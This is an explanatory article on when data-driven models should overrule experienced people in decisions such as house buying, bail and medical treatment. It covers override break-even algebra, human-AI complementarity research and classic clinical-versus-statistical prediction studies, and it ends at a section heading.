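# When data-driven systems should overrule human judgement in high-stakes decisions, and how people keep control

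## Who decides when a model and an experienced person disagree

Hospitals, courts, employers and retailers use statistical models to help decide whom to treat first, whom to release before trial, whom to interview and what to buy. A *model* here is any statistical rule, algorithm or AI system that turns data into a prediction, recommendation or decision, from a points score on paper to a neural network. When a model's recommendation differs from the judgement of someone who knows the work, the organisation needs a rule for which to follow. Psychologists have compared models with human judgement since the 1950s, and economists, computer scientists and lawyers joined them later, but their answers still conflict.

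Some companies buy houses, repair them and resell them. Suppose one company's pricing model estimates that a house will resell for $400,000 and recommends a bid of $360,000. A buyer who has worked in the city for fifteen years doesn't want to bid, because lorries have used the street as a short cut since a nearby bridge closed. She is an *operator*, a person with working experience of the activity the model advises on. The house is a *disputed case* because she favours a different action from the one the model recommends. If she refuses to bid, her refusal is an *override*. Some companies also employ a *reviewer* to check a model's output before it takes effect, and the reviewer may know much less about the streets than the operator does.

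The lorries are *private information*: a fact relevant to the case that the buyer knows and the model's data do not contain. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), a theory paper, treats it as whatever the person observes beyond the algorithm's message, which the designers may be unable to see or control. But the buyer may also be influenced by resentment at having lost money on the same street in 2019. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write a model's forecast as f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts. They write a person's forecast as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that never reached the data and ε for noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. The buyer's disagreement is useful if it comes from U and costs money if it comes from ε. Her manager hears only that the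 street is wrong, so cannot easily tell whether her disagreement comes from U or ε.

The closed bridge is a small case of *distribution shift*, a change in the world that makes new cases unlike those the model learned from. The buyer can supply the missing fact when one street changes, but when a whole market changes, the model's errors will all be in the same direction. Moving a model to a new hospital or city causes much the same problem. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers usually build such systems for a different population or task from the one they end up serving. They cite outside checks in which a widely used sepsis alert missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Those figures alone do not show how much of the failure came from the change of setting.

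People also trust models too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. For example, a tired buyer might sign the $360,000 bid despite the lorries rumbling past. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a model after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. The same buyer might ignore the model for a year because it once led her to overpay.

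### Prediction, objective and action

The common description of a bid like this one, "the data decided", conflates a prediction (what the house will fetch), an objective (what the company is trying to achieve) and an action (what to offer the seller).

Zillow Offers, the house-buying arm that the property website Zillow ran from 2018 to 2021, shows how much a model's forecasts can differ from the decisions a company makes with them. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), a teaching case on its closure, describes a pricing algorithm with a low published error rate. Zillow calculated that rate by comparing each estimate with the sale price on the day of sale, but a company that resells houses needs to predict the price at an unknown later date, after repairs. Management set a target of $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years, and in 2021 the company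 sometimes decided to bid many thousands of dollars above the algorithm's figure to win over sellers. When the chief executive closed the business, he blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. Gudigantala and Mehrotra accept that the forecasts had shortcomings but put much of the blame on the growth target and the company's efforts to reach it.

In courts, too, predicting risk is separate from deciding what to do about it. Suppose a score gives a defendant a 35% chance of rearrest. Whether that counts as high risk is a question of values, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress, because a lower cut-off catches more people who would reoffend but also flags more who would not. Judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, which a forecast of rearrest doesn't cover.

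A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that an organisation optimises a model for in place of what it wants. Amazon's *2005 Letter to Shareholders*, signed by its founder Jeff Bezos, gives an example. The company could predict fairly accurately how many more units a price cut would sell, and the extra sales almost never made up for the cut in the short term, so the calculation always favoured raising prices. Amazon kept lowering them. Bezos accepted the forecast, but it covered weeks and quarters, and he cared about cash flow over five or ten years, which nobody could estimate numerically.

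So it matters whether a dissenter is disputing a prediction or an objective. The buyer with the lorries disputes a prediction, and if the company buys the house anyway, the resale price will be evidence for or against her. Bezos disputed an objective, so more data on that quarter's sales could not have shown him to be wrong.

### Four arrangements

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An organisation ends up with one of four arrangements, depending on how far through these steps it lets the model go.

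A company can let the model act alone, sending the model's recommended bid as its offer without anyone forming a second opinion. There are then no overrides, and the company can't see which cases an experienced person would have disputed. Zillow Offers came close to this in 2021, when it began using its algorithm's estimate directly as the cash offer for certain homes.

Another option is for the model to act on ordinary cases and people to handle the exceptions. This needs *deferral*, a rule for which cases the model hands to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers did not build in a handover. It suggests that a welfare system should alert a caseworker when, for example,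 income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. Such alerts would help with inconsistent files but not with the house, because a rule that looks for oddities in the model's data will not find lorries that are missing from the data.

In the next arrangement, the model's recommendation takes effect unless a person overrides it. Zillow Offers began with something close to this. Its pricing experts vetted each bid and adjusted it for what they knew of the local market. In 2021 the company asked these experts to stop questioning the model's estimates and barred them from making changes. Even when people are formally allowed to override the model, they may not do it. EDPS describes operators who hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right, and who feel unqualified to challenge output based on specialised data. Some organisations require a reviewer's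 approval before the output is used. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

Finally, the person decides, with the model as one input among several, and nothing happens until she does. American judges who see a risk score before setting bail work this way, and they often disagree with the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges' decisions with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score. In 20.7% of all cases that judges decided without the score, the judge chose a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return) and the score's recommendation was cash bail. Substantial disagreement remained when judges did see the score, and in both groups the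 score's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions. Under this arrangement, the model may have little influence. Liu and colleagues cite a large trial of a tool that suggested programmes for jobseekers, in which caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions.

The official division of decisions between people and tools may differ from what happens in practice. Chief Talent Officer's *Set the AI influence ceiling before your tools set it for you* (2026), a trade article, imagines a job with 600 applicants. A screening tool removes 450 of them, and a manager reads the other 150, interviews eight and makes an offer. The manager is officially the decision-maker, but the tool alone removed the 450. The article also gives a plausible but hypothetical account of how a company gets there. A tool summarises CVs, then ranks them, then someone sets a cut-off because there are too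 many to read, and then the cut-off starts triggering rejection emails, all without anybody approving the change. The article proposes a four-step scale of influence (assist, inform, recommend, determine), which it acknowledges nobody has validated. Lawyers and philosophers have a stricter standard for someone in the manager's position, *meaningful human control*, which requires people to have the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and to be able to answer for it.

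### Repeated decisions, strategic decisions and stakes

Amazon's 2005 letter distinguishes decisions that data can largely settle from those that depend more on judgement, and much of the argument over models depends on this distinction. Amazon was keeping over a million different items in its warehouses and turning its stock over more than fourteen times a year. It used past purchases to forecast demand and its variability, and each supplier's record to estimate delivery times. A bad stock order leads to shortages or unsold goods within weeks, and thousands of similar orders follow. For such decisions, Bezos wrote, judgement and opinion serve "only as junior partners". Bail is also a repeated decision with a fairly quick outcome, since the court can see whether a released defendant returns.

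Strategic decisions are rare, take years to play out and are hard to evaluate afterwards. In 2000 Amazon let outside sellers compete with it on its own product pages. Its buyers objected that this would make stock harder to forecast and could leave them with unsold goods. Management relied on its own judgement and went ahead, though it could not prove in advance that it was right. By 2005 outside sellers accounted for 28% of units sold, up from 6%. This is Amazon's own account of a success, and nobody can know what would have happened if it had kept the pages to itself. The disagreement was also between experienced staff and their bosses, with no model involved.

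Some decisions combine repeated choices that have measurable results with a strategic choice. Zillow bid on houses repeatedly and could measure the result of each bid. Choosing to buy houses at a rate of $20 billion a year was a strategic decision, and a model that priced single houses was little help with it.

Either sort of decision can be high-stakes. The stakes depend partly on the possible loss, both in a single case and across all cases. One bad house might cost Zillow Offers tens of thousands of dollars, but it bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, so even a small pricing error common to all of them could add up to a large loss. The stakes are also higher when a decision is hard to reverse. Amazon's 2016 shareholder letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, recommends a light process for "two-way doors", decisions that the company can undo. A house buyer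 can resell, usually at a loss, but a defendant who spends three months in jail before trial can't get that time back.

Who bears the loss also matters. The house-buying company mostly risks its own money, whereas a judge who misjudges a risk harms a defendant or a future victim. Liu and colleagues point out that the people affected by public systems of this kind can only respond, appeal or contest. In its checklist, EDPS (2026) accordingly asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter checks elsewhere. This is sensible advice about how much care to take, but it doesn't settle whether the person or the model is more likely to be right in a disputed case.

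### The case for each side, and the evidence

The case for letting the model decide starts with its record. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) summarises comparisons, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's in 1954, that have found statistical rules better than people at prediction. A model also weighs the same facts the same way every time. People who can override it will do so when they feel strongly, which may not be when they know most.

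The operator, however, may know a decisive fact that the model lacks. She may notice that conditions have changed before the change appears in the data, and she can object that the company is pursuing the wrong target. After Zillow Offers closed, a Phoenix estate agent told The Real Deal (2021), a property trade publication, that the failure "reinforces the need for a local area expert". Local agents sell that expertise, so the agent had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the same article notes that Zillow's competitors had long used computer programs to buy and sell homes for profit.

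Both arguments can be right about different houses. The disagreement is about how often overrides reflect real information rather than noise, and whether anyone can tell which beforehand. Many organisations hope to avoid choosing between the person and the model through *complementarity*, where the two together do better than either alone. The EDPS lists this as a flawed assumption about oversight, because a badly designed pairing can combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility.

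It is hard to collect evidence on who is right because outcomes are observed only for some decisions, which researchers call the problem of *selective labels*. If the buyer refuses the house, the company never learns what it would have made on it. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) describes the same problem in Pennsylvania's courts, where nobody can observe whether a defendant who was refused bail would have come back for trial. A model trained on such records learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of an outcome given the recorded facts and a decision to release, but the court needs P(Y | X), the chance given those facts whether or not the defendant is released. The two can differ widely if judges detained people for unrecorded reasons.

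Good forecasts do not guarantee better decisions either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a score can predict well and still be no more accurate than judges, and that even a score that outperforms judges may not improve their decisions when they receive it as advice. Liu and colleagues cite mixed results from working programmes. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of a dropout warning system in Wisconsin schools suggested little or no effect.

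Nearly all of the research on overrides concerns repeated decisions. Bezos noted the same imbalance in a footnote to his 2005 letter, where he remarked that operating decisions get a disproportionate share of study, probably because they are easier to quantify.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Under which assumptions a right to override helps or hurts | Whether those assumptions hold in a given organisation |
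| Comparisons on recorded cases | Whether a rule forecasts better than experts did on the same files | What would have followed from decisions nobody took |
| Laboratory experiments | How people respond to advice when the researcher controls whether it is correct | How they act with real stakes and private information |
| Override records from working organisations | How often people depart from the model, and how those cases turned out | How the same cases would have turned out under the model's choice, without further assumptions |
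| Randomised field trials | Whether introducing a model changed outcomes | Which part of the programme made the difference; what to do about one-off strategic choices |
| Case reports | How a particular failure unfolded, and who gave warning | How often such warnings are wrong, since few people write up false alarms |

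## Theory: when an override is worth allowing

Take a disputed case with two possible actions, one of which will turn out to be better. The person favours one and the model the other, so exactly one of them is right. Let q be the chance that it is the person. Let L_M be the loss if the organisation follows the model and the model is wrong, and L_H the loss if it carries out the override and the person is wrong. Following the model then has an expected loss of q × L_M, because the model is wrong whenever the person is right. Overriding has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L_H. So overriding is better when

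q × L_M > (1 − q) × L_H, or equivalently q > L_H / (L_M + L_H).

If a wrong override does as much harm as following a wrong model, the person has to be right in more than half of her overrides. The more harm following a wrong model does compared with a wrong override, the less often she has to be right.

Doctors use the same algebra to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic version. B is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment and H is what a patient without it loses. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which is the break-even rule with B in place of L_M and H in place of L_H. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Clinicians may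 treat for malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

Suppose buying the house on the lorry route would lose the company $45,000 if the buyer is right about the street and make it $15,000 if she is wrong. Then L_M is $45,000, and L_H is the $15,000 profit the company would forgo by listening to her. The break-even q is 15/60, or 25%, so her refusal is worth accepting even if she is wrong in two out of three such disputes.

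The losses can also vary from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the principle that a decision-maker should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. In its example, a bank that refuses a card payment loses $20 if the payment was legitimate, because it annoys the customer, and gains $20 if it was fraudulent. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 payment only once it passes about 15%.

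### A thousand decisions

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. An operator disputes 100 cases and is right in 40. If the organisation allows every override, she corrects 40 of the model's errors and adds 60 of her own, so errors rise from 100 to 120. Her q is 40%, and when the losses are equal, overrides help only if q is above 50%.

Her overall accuracy would have been a poor guide to this. Judging all 1,000 cases alone, she would make the same 120 errors, which makes her accuracy 88%, against the model's 90%. A manager who knew only those two figures could overrate her judgement in a dispute, because most of her 88% comes from cases on which she and the model agree. If d is the share of cases in dispute, her accuracy minus the model's equals d × (2q − 1), so the same gap of two percentage points fits many values of q. If she and the model disagreed on only 20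 cases, she would be wrong in all of them. If they disagreed on 200, she would be right in 90, or 45%.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses seven clinical studies. In one, radiologists read knee scans alone, then saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI system, then gave a final answer. Their first readings were right 76% of the time. When they disagreed with the system and kept their own diagnosis, they were right in 202 of 440 readings (46%).

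The losses are seldom equal when the dispute is about safety. Suppose that in all 100 disputes the model recommends carrying on and the operator wants to stop, and that the operator is right in 40 of them. A missed hazard is a loss of 20 and a needless stop is a loss of 1. Following the model leads to 40 missed hazards, a total loss of 40 × 20 = 800. Following the operator leads to 60 needless stops, a total loss of 60 × 1 = 60. Overriding breaks even when q, the share of disputes in which the operator is right, is 1/21, or about 5%. The same override policy made things worse when the losses were equal. Here it reduces the total loss by more than 90%, although the operator is no better at spotting errors.

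She should have much less freedom to override the model when it recommends stopping and she wants to carry on. The loss is then 20 if she wrongly overrides the model and 1 if she wrongly follows it, so she would have to be right more than 95% of the time to justify overriding it. A factory is therefore being consistent when it lets any worker stop the line but lets almost nobody restart it against an alarm.

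Managers who can't put a figure on the harm from a hazard can instead look at the trade-off a threshold implies. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of a tool for heart patients, uses a standard conversion in which a threshold of p counts one missed case as being as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. Choosing 5% therefore means accepting 19 needless stops to avoid one missed hazard, while choosing 20% means accepting four.

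### The cost of false alarms

Sixty needless stops may do more damage than calculated above, because somebody has to investigate each warning, and people who have heard many false alarms pay less attention to the next one.

If investigating each warning adds a loss of c, whether or not the warning is right, the break-even q becomes (L_H + c)/(L_M + L_H). With c at 3, it rises from 5% to 19%, and the total loss from heeding all 100 warnings is 360, still less than the 800 from ignoring them. With c at 8, the total loss from heeding them is 860 and the break-even q is 43%. The operator is right only 40% of the time, so the organisation would then do better to ignore her.

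It could also check each warning before stopping anything. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining reports about possibly faulty answers, gives the rule that an answer should go to review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from releasing a faulty answer. At a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of that loss but not if it costs 40%. The rule assumes that reviewers catch the fault, since it includes no loss after review.

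The effect of dulled attention is harder to estimate because it extends to alarms that nobody disputes. Suppose the needless stops make the crew slower to react elsewhere, and they miss ten hazards they would otherwise have caught. That raises the loss from heeding the operator from 60 to 260, still far below the 800 from ignoring her. But if only six of her 100 warnings had been right, the loss would be 120 from ignoring her and 94 from heeding her, and just two extra missed hazards would make ignoring her the better choice. The objection therefore weakens as q rises above the break-even point.

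People may also warn more often once they know that a warning will stop the work. If the operator raises another 300 warnings and is right in six of them, the extra stops cost 294 and prevent losses of only 120. Yet she is right in 46 of all 400 warnings, or 11.5%, which is well above 5%. The organisation should therefore look at q for the additional warnings, which is only 2%, rather than the average over all warnings.

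*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) makes the related complaint that researchers who test for complementarity between people and AI usually look only at the gain in accuracy, and leave out the monitoring, training and time it required.

### What complementarity requires

An organisation can allow some overrides and refuse others. In the earlier example with equal losses, suppose that 30 of the operator's 100 disputes concern something she has seen on site, and she is right in 25 of them. The other 70 are hunches, and she is right in 15. If the organisation allows only the 30, errors fall from 100 to 80 (100 − 25 + 5). This is fewer than the model alone makes (100) or the operator alone makes (120), so the combination achieves complementarity.

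An override can improve on the model's output only if the operator's opinion contains something the output doesn't, usually private information. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) analyse the reverse case, in which a forecaster decides whether to use an AI's estimate. They remove the part of the AI's estimate that the forecaster's own estimate would have predicted. If the remainder correlates at all with the truth, and the forecaster knows how the two are related, she can use it to improve her forecast. The same algebra applies when an operator's opinion is added to a model's output.

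The person and the model also have to make errors on different cases. The operator overlooked 60 of the model's 100 errors, so she could have corrected at most 40, however good her judgement was when she disagreed with it. Byun and Wilder show that overlap matters even more when the forecaster is unsure how good the AI is. If her errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, and she can be confident of some minimum correlation between the AI's estimates and the truth, some way of using the AI is guaranteed to help. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when γ < δ × s, where γ is the largest covariance between their errors that she considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, and s is the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise. So the more their errors overlap,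 the more closely the AI's estimates must track the truth, or the noisier her own must be, for the guarantee to hold.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96, and adding the AI forecasts gave no measurable improvement over the best use of the human forecasts alone. On 43 social-science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and the improvement was under 3%. They also tried prompts that told the AI to argue against the obvious answer or to correct for human mistakes. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

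A person with useful information must also know when to insist on their own judgement. In another study that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips with a working AI tool. They disagreed with the tool on 2,572 readings, and their first diagnosis was right in 58% of these. They kept that diagnosis in 1,205 readings and were right in 79% of those. When they switched to the tool's diagnosis, it was right about 60% of the time. Their overall final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the tool.

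Campagner and colleagues prove that this pattern is necessary and sufficient for complementarity, provided the person keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. When they disagree, she must be right in more than half of the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the model must be right in more than half of those where she adopts its answer. The final answers differ from the model's only where she overrode it, so they are more accurate than the model's only if her right overrides outnumber her wrong ones, which is the break-even rule with equal losses.

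In three of the seven studies, the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone, and 59% to 83% of overrides were right. In the other four, 39% to 49% of overrides were right, and the AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all of them. The lower rate seems to arise because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to find, so people who keep overriding it as often as before will more often be wrong. Campagner and colleagues instead call the result a "dominance trap", in which a strong system weakens people's efforts to correct it. But by their own counts, the clinicians in those four studies kept their diagnosis in 68% to 87% of disagreements, so they were not giving way too easily. All four studies used simulated AI, so the rates may not carry over to real tools.

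### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that it is not safe to replace the record-keeping with any rule like asking the person and the model how confident they are and following whichever is more confident.

Peng and colleagues consider two or more forecasters, human or machine, who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Every forecaster is calibrated, so when one gives 80%, the answer is yes in 80% of those cases. A fixed rule uses only these probabilities to choose yes or no. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so a wrong yes and a wrong no count equally. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate forecaster. This requirement is weak, but they prove that a rule can meet it only by always following the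 same forecaster. The only exceptions are cases in which another forecaster is completely certain and, trivially, how the rule breaks an exact 50–50 tie.

A small example, adapted from their proof, shows what goes wrong.

| Number of cases | Correct answer | Person's probability of yes | Model's probability of yes | Answer of the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 80% | 33% | Yes (wrong) |
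| 8 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| 2 | No | 33% | 80% | Yes (wrong) |
| 8 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | Yes |

Both forecasters are calibrated here. For example, the person gives 80% to ten cases, and the answer is yes in eight. The person and the model each get 3 of the 22 cases wrong on their own. Following the more confident forecaster gets 4 wrong, and so does averaging their probabilities. This happens because an 80% forecast is right on average over all ten cases, but the answer is always no in the two where the other forecaster gives 33%. Peng and colleagues note that a forecast is generally no longer calibrated once you know what the other forecaster predicted. This is also why an operator's general confidence can't stand in for q.

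A company with records of past disputes could notice that the answer is no when the forecasts are 80% and 33%, and would then get all 22 cases right. The theorem therefore rules out only getting complementarity from calibrated probabilities alone, without either independent errors or some knowledge of how the two sets of forecasts behave together. Methods that train a model to defer to people rely on records of this sort. The theorem is also a worst-case result. Each rule does badly in some setting, but that setting may not resemble a real hospital or court. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers or with other ways of scoring. Under squared error, for example, averaging the probabilities is never worse than the worse forecaster. Their proof also doesn't cover decisions in which one error is twenty times as serious as the other.

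The exception for certainty suggests a workable division of labour, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrules only obvious mistakes, such as a bid on a house that burned down last night. The exception does not cover someone who is 95% sure, or someone who feels certain but is wrong one time in ten.

### Accurate on past data and wrong to follow

A model with an excellent record can still give bad recommendations, often because it optimises a proxy for the real goal. For example, a call centre might want to solve customers' problems but measure calls per hour. Suppose the number of problems solved is proportional to x(20 − x), where x is the number of calls an hour. Staff have always taken between four and eight calls an hour, and over that range problems solved rise from 64 to 96. Scheduling software that maximises calls will push past ten an hour, where problems solved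 peak at 100, and at sixteen they are back down to 64. This can happen even if the software forecasts call volume perfectly. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An operator who objects at twelve calls an hour will seem to be wrong if the company judges the dispute by calls taken, so the company has to judge it by problems solved.

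Acting on a model's estimates can also select for its mistakes. Suppose the house-buying model overvalues half of all houses by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount, so its average error is zero and a test on past sales would show no bias. Owners know their houses and are more willing to sell when an offer is too high. If the company bids on 100 houses and buys 40 that it overvalued and 10 that it undervalued, it has overvalued its purchases by an average of $12,000.

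Even accuracy can be a poor guide to which decisions cost least. Standard learning methods aim for the fewest errors, which, as Elkan notes, means acting on the more likely answer. Suppose 100 jobs each carry a 10% chance of a hazard and, as before, carrying on despite a hazard costs 20 and stopping needlessly costs 1. A model that always recommends carrying on would be right about 90 times and cost about 200, while always stopping would be right about 10 times but cost only about 90. An operator doesn't need to override such a model job by job. Elkan advises keeping its probabilities and using them to calculate the action with the lowest expected cost.

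After a distribution shift, the model's probabilities are out of date. If the only change is in how common an outcome is, Elkan's formula corrects for it. Suppose 5% of houses lost money in the period when the company trained its model, and the model gives a particular house a 20% chance of doing so. If the market has turned and 20% of houses now lose money, the correct figure for that house is 54%. The formula assumes that loss-making houses have become more common but otherwise look the same as before. If they are losing money for a new reason, such as lorries, reweighting the old data will not reveal it. An operator who has noticed the change will be right more often than her past record suggests. But her experience also comes from the old market, so she may be as out of date as the model. Ferrario and colleagues point out that little is known about whether complementarity persists after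 such a change.

The break-even rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Pauker and Kassirer's version applies when a doctor has no further test available, as Djulbegovic and colleagues explain, but organisations can often learn more before they commit. Suppose a warehouse costs $100 million to build and is equally likely to be worth $160 million or $60 million, depending on whether a large customer renews its contract next year. A model correctly values it at $110 million on average and recommends building now, for an expected gain of $10 million. If the company waits, it will build only if the customer renews, so it has a half chance of gaining $60 million, or an expected gain of $30 million. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than $20 million.

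Economists call this advantage option value, and it exists because the company can't undo the building. If it could sell an unwanted warehouse for the full $100 million, building now would also gain $30 million on average, and there would be no reason to delay. An operator who says "not yet" may accept every number in the model's forecast, so showing that the forecast is accurate doesn't answer her objection. The company can fairly ask her what it will learn by waiting and whether that could change its decision, because a delay that can't change the decision only costs money.

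### The numbers that theory cannot supply

An organisation still has to find its own values for q and the two losses, and the losses depend partly on what people care about. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the treatment threshold by adding a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Suppose a disease seriously harms 25% of the people who have it, and treatment prevents 80% of that harm but seriously harms 2% of the people who take it. A patient who weighs both harms equally should accept treatment once the chance of disease passes 10%, while one who gives the treatment's harms three times as much weight should accept it only above 30%.

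Researchers sometimes deal with this by reporting results for a range of values. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, gives wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal allocation sequence a weight of 1 and varies the weight of wrongly taking one out from 0.1 to 9. As that weight rises, the probability of being right that is required to keep a kidney in the sequence falls from 91% to 10%. Reporting the range is honest, but someone still has to choose a single value to decide what to do with an actual kidney.

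Estimating q requires outcomes from disputed cases, but many of these are missing because of selective labels. Override records from shops, public agencies and courts give some estimates. But when a crew stops a machine and never finds out whether it would have failed, the estimate of q will be too low if we count the stop as a false alarm and too high if we count it as a disaster averted.

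## Experts and statistical rules compared on the same cases

One way to test whether a person or a model predicts better is to give both the same past cases, withhold the outcomes and compare how often each is right. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the method to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 recorded facts about each offender, such as the crime, the sentence and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They left many cases undecided, whereas the count produced a prediction for every offender.

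Extra information doesn't necessarily help the expert. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of first-year grades with an equation that used only school grades and an aptitude test. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about each student's life, and an interview. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

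By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and Paul Meehl reviewed them in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A prediction is "clinical" when someone weighs the evidence in their head, and "statistical" when a formula or table combines it. Meehl judged that the clinicians had done better in one study, but after a critic corrected its statistics, the formula had done at least as well in every study.

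Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Grove and Meehl, a study was included only if the expert and the formula judged the same people and the expert had at least all the information that went into the formula. In most of the studies, the expert had more. A study counted as a win for either side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won 64 studies, the expert won 8, and 64 were roughly tied. Training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common.

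Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding a case by conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason to use formulas for routine cases. But nearly half of the studies were ties, and a tie doesn't show that the expert's judgement is worse.

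### Why crude formulas do well

A formula can predict better than experts even if nobody has fitted its weights to outcomes. Dawes (1979) tested such formulas in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The simplest puts all the variables on the same scale, then adds those expected to predict success and subtracts those expected to predict failure. For graduate students at the University of Oregon, the variables were a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. The result correlated 0.48 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with those later ratings, although that figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

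The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in the five studies that Dawes compares.

| Task | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights, correct signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists diagnosing neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students predicting other Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
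| Oregon students predicting Illinois students' grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon admissions committee predicting staff ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Volunteers estimating the value of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights did better than fitted weights in three of the four rows that have both figures, though two of those rows concern the same students. This is partly because different weightings usually rank people in a similar order. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, and it is higher if X and Y tend to rise together. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in a small sample, so Dawes recommends preferring them to equal weights only when there are at least 15 or 20 cases per variable.

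Even a crude formula contains a lot of human expertise, because someone had to choose the variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In an earlier paper with Bernard Corrigan, Dawes wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Experts are good at knowing what to look at. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did predict survival when a regression combined them.

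Bank loan officers were also bad at combining information. In another study, 43 of them tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better.

### Why experts fall behind

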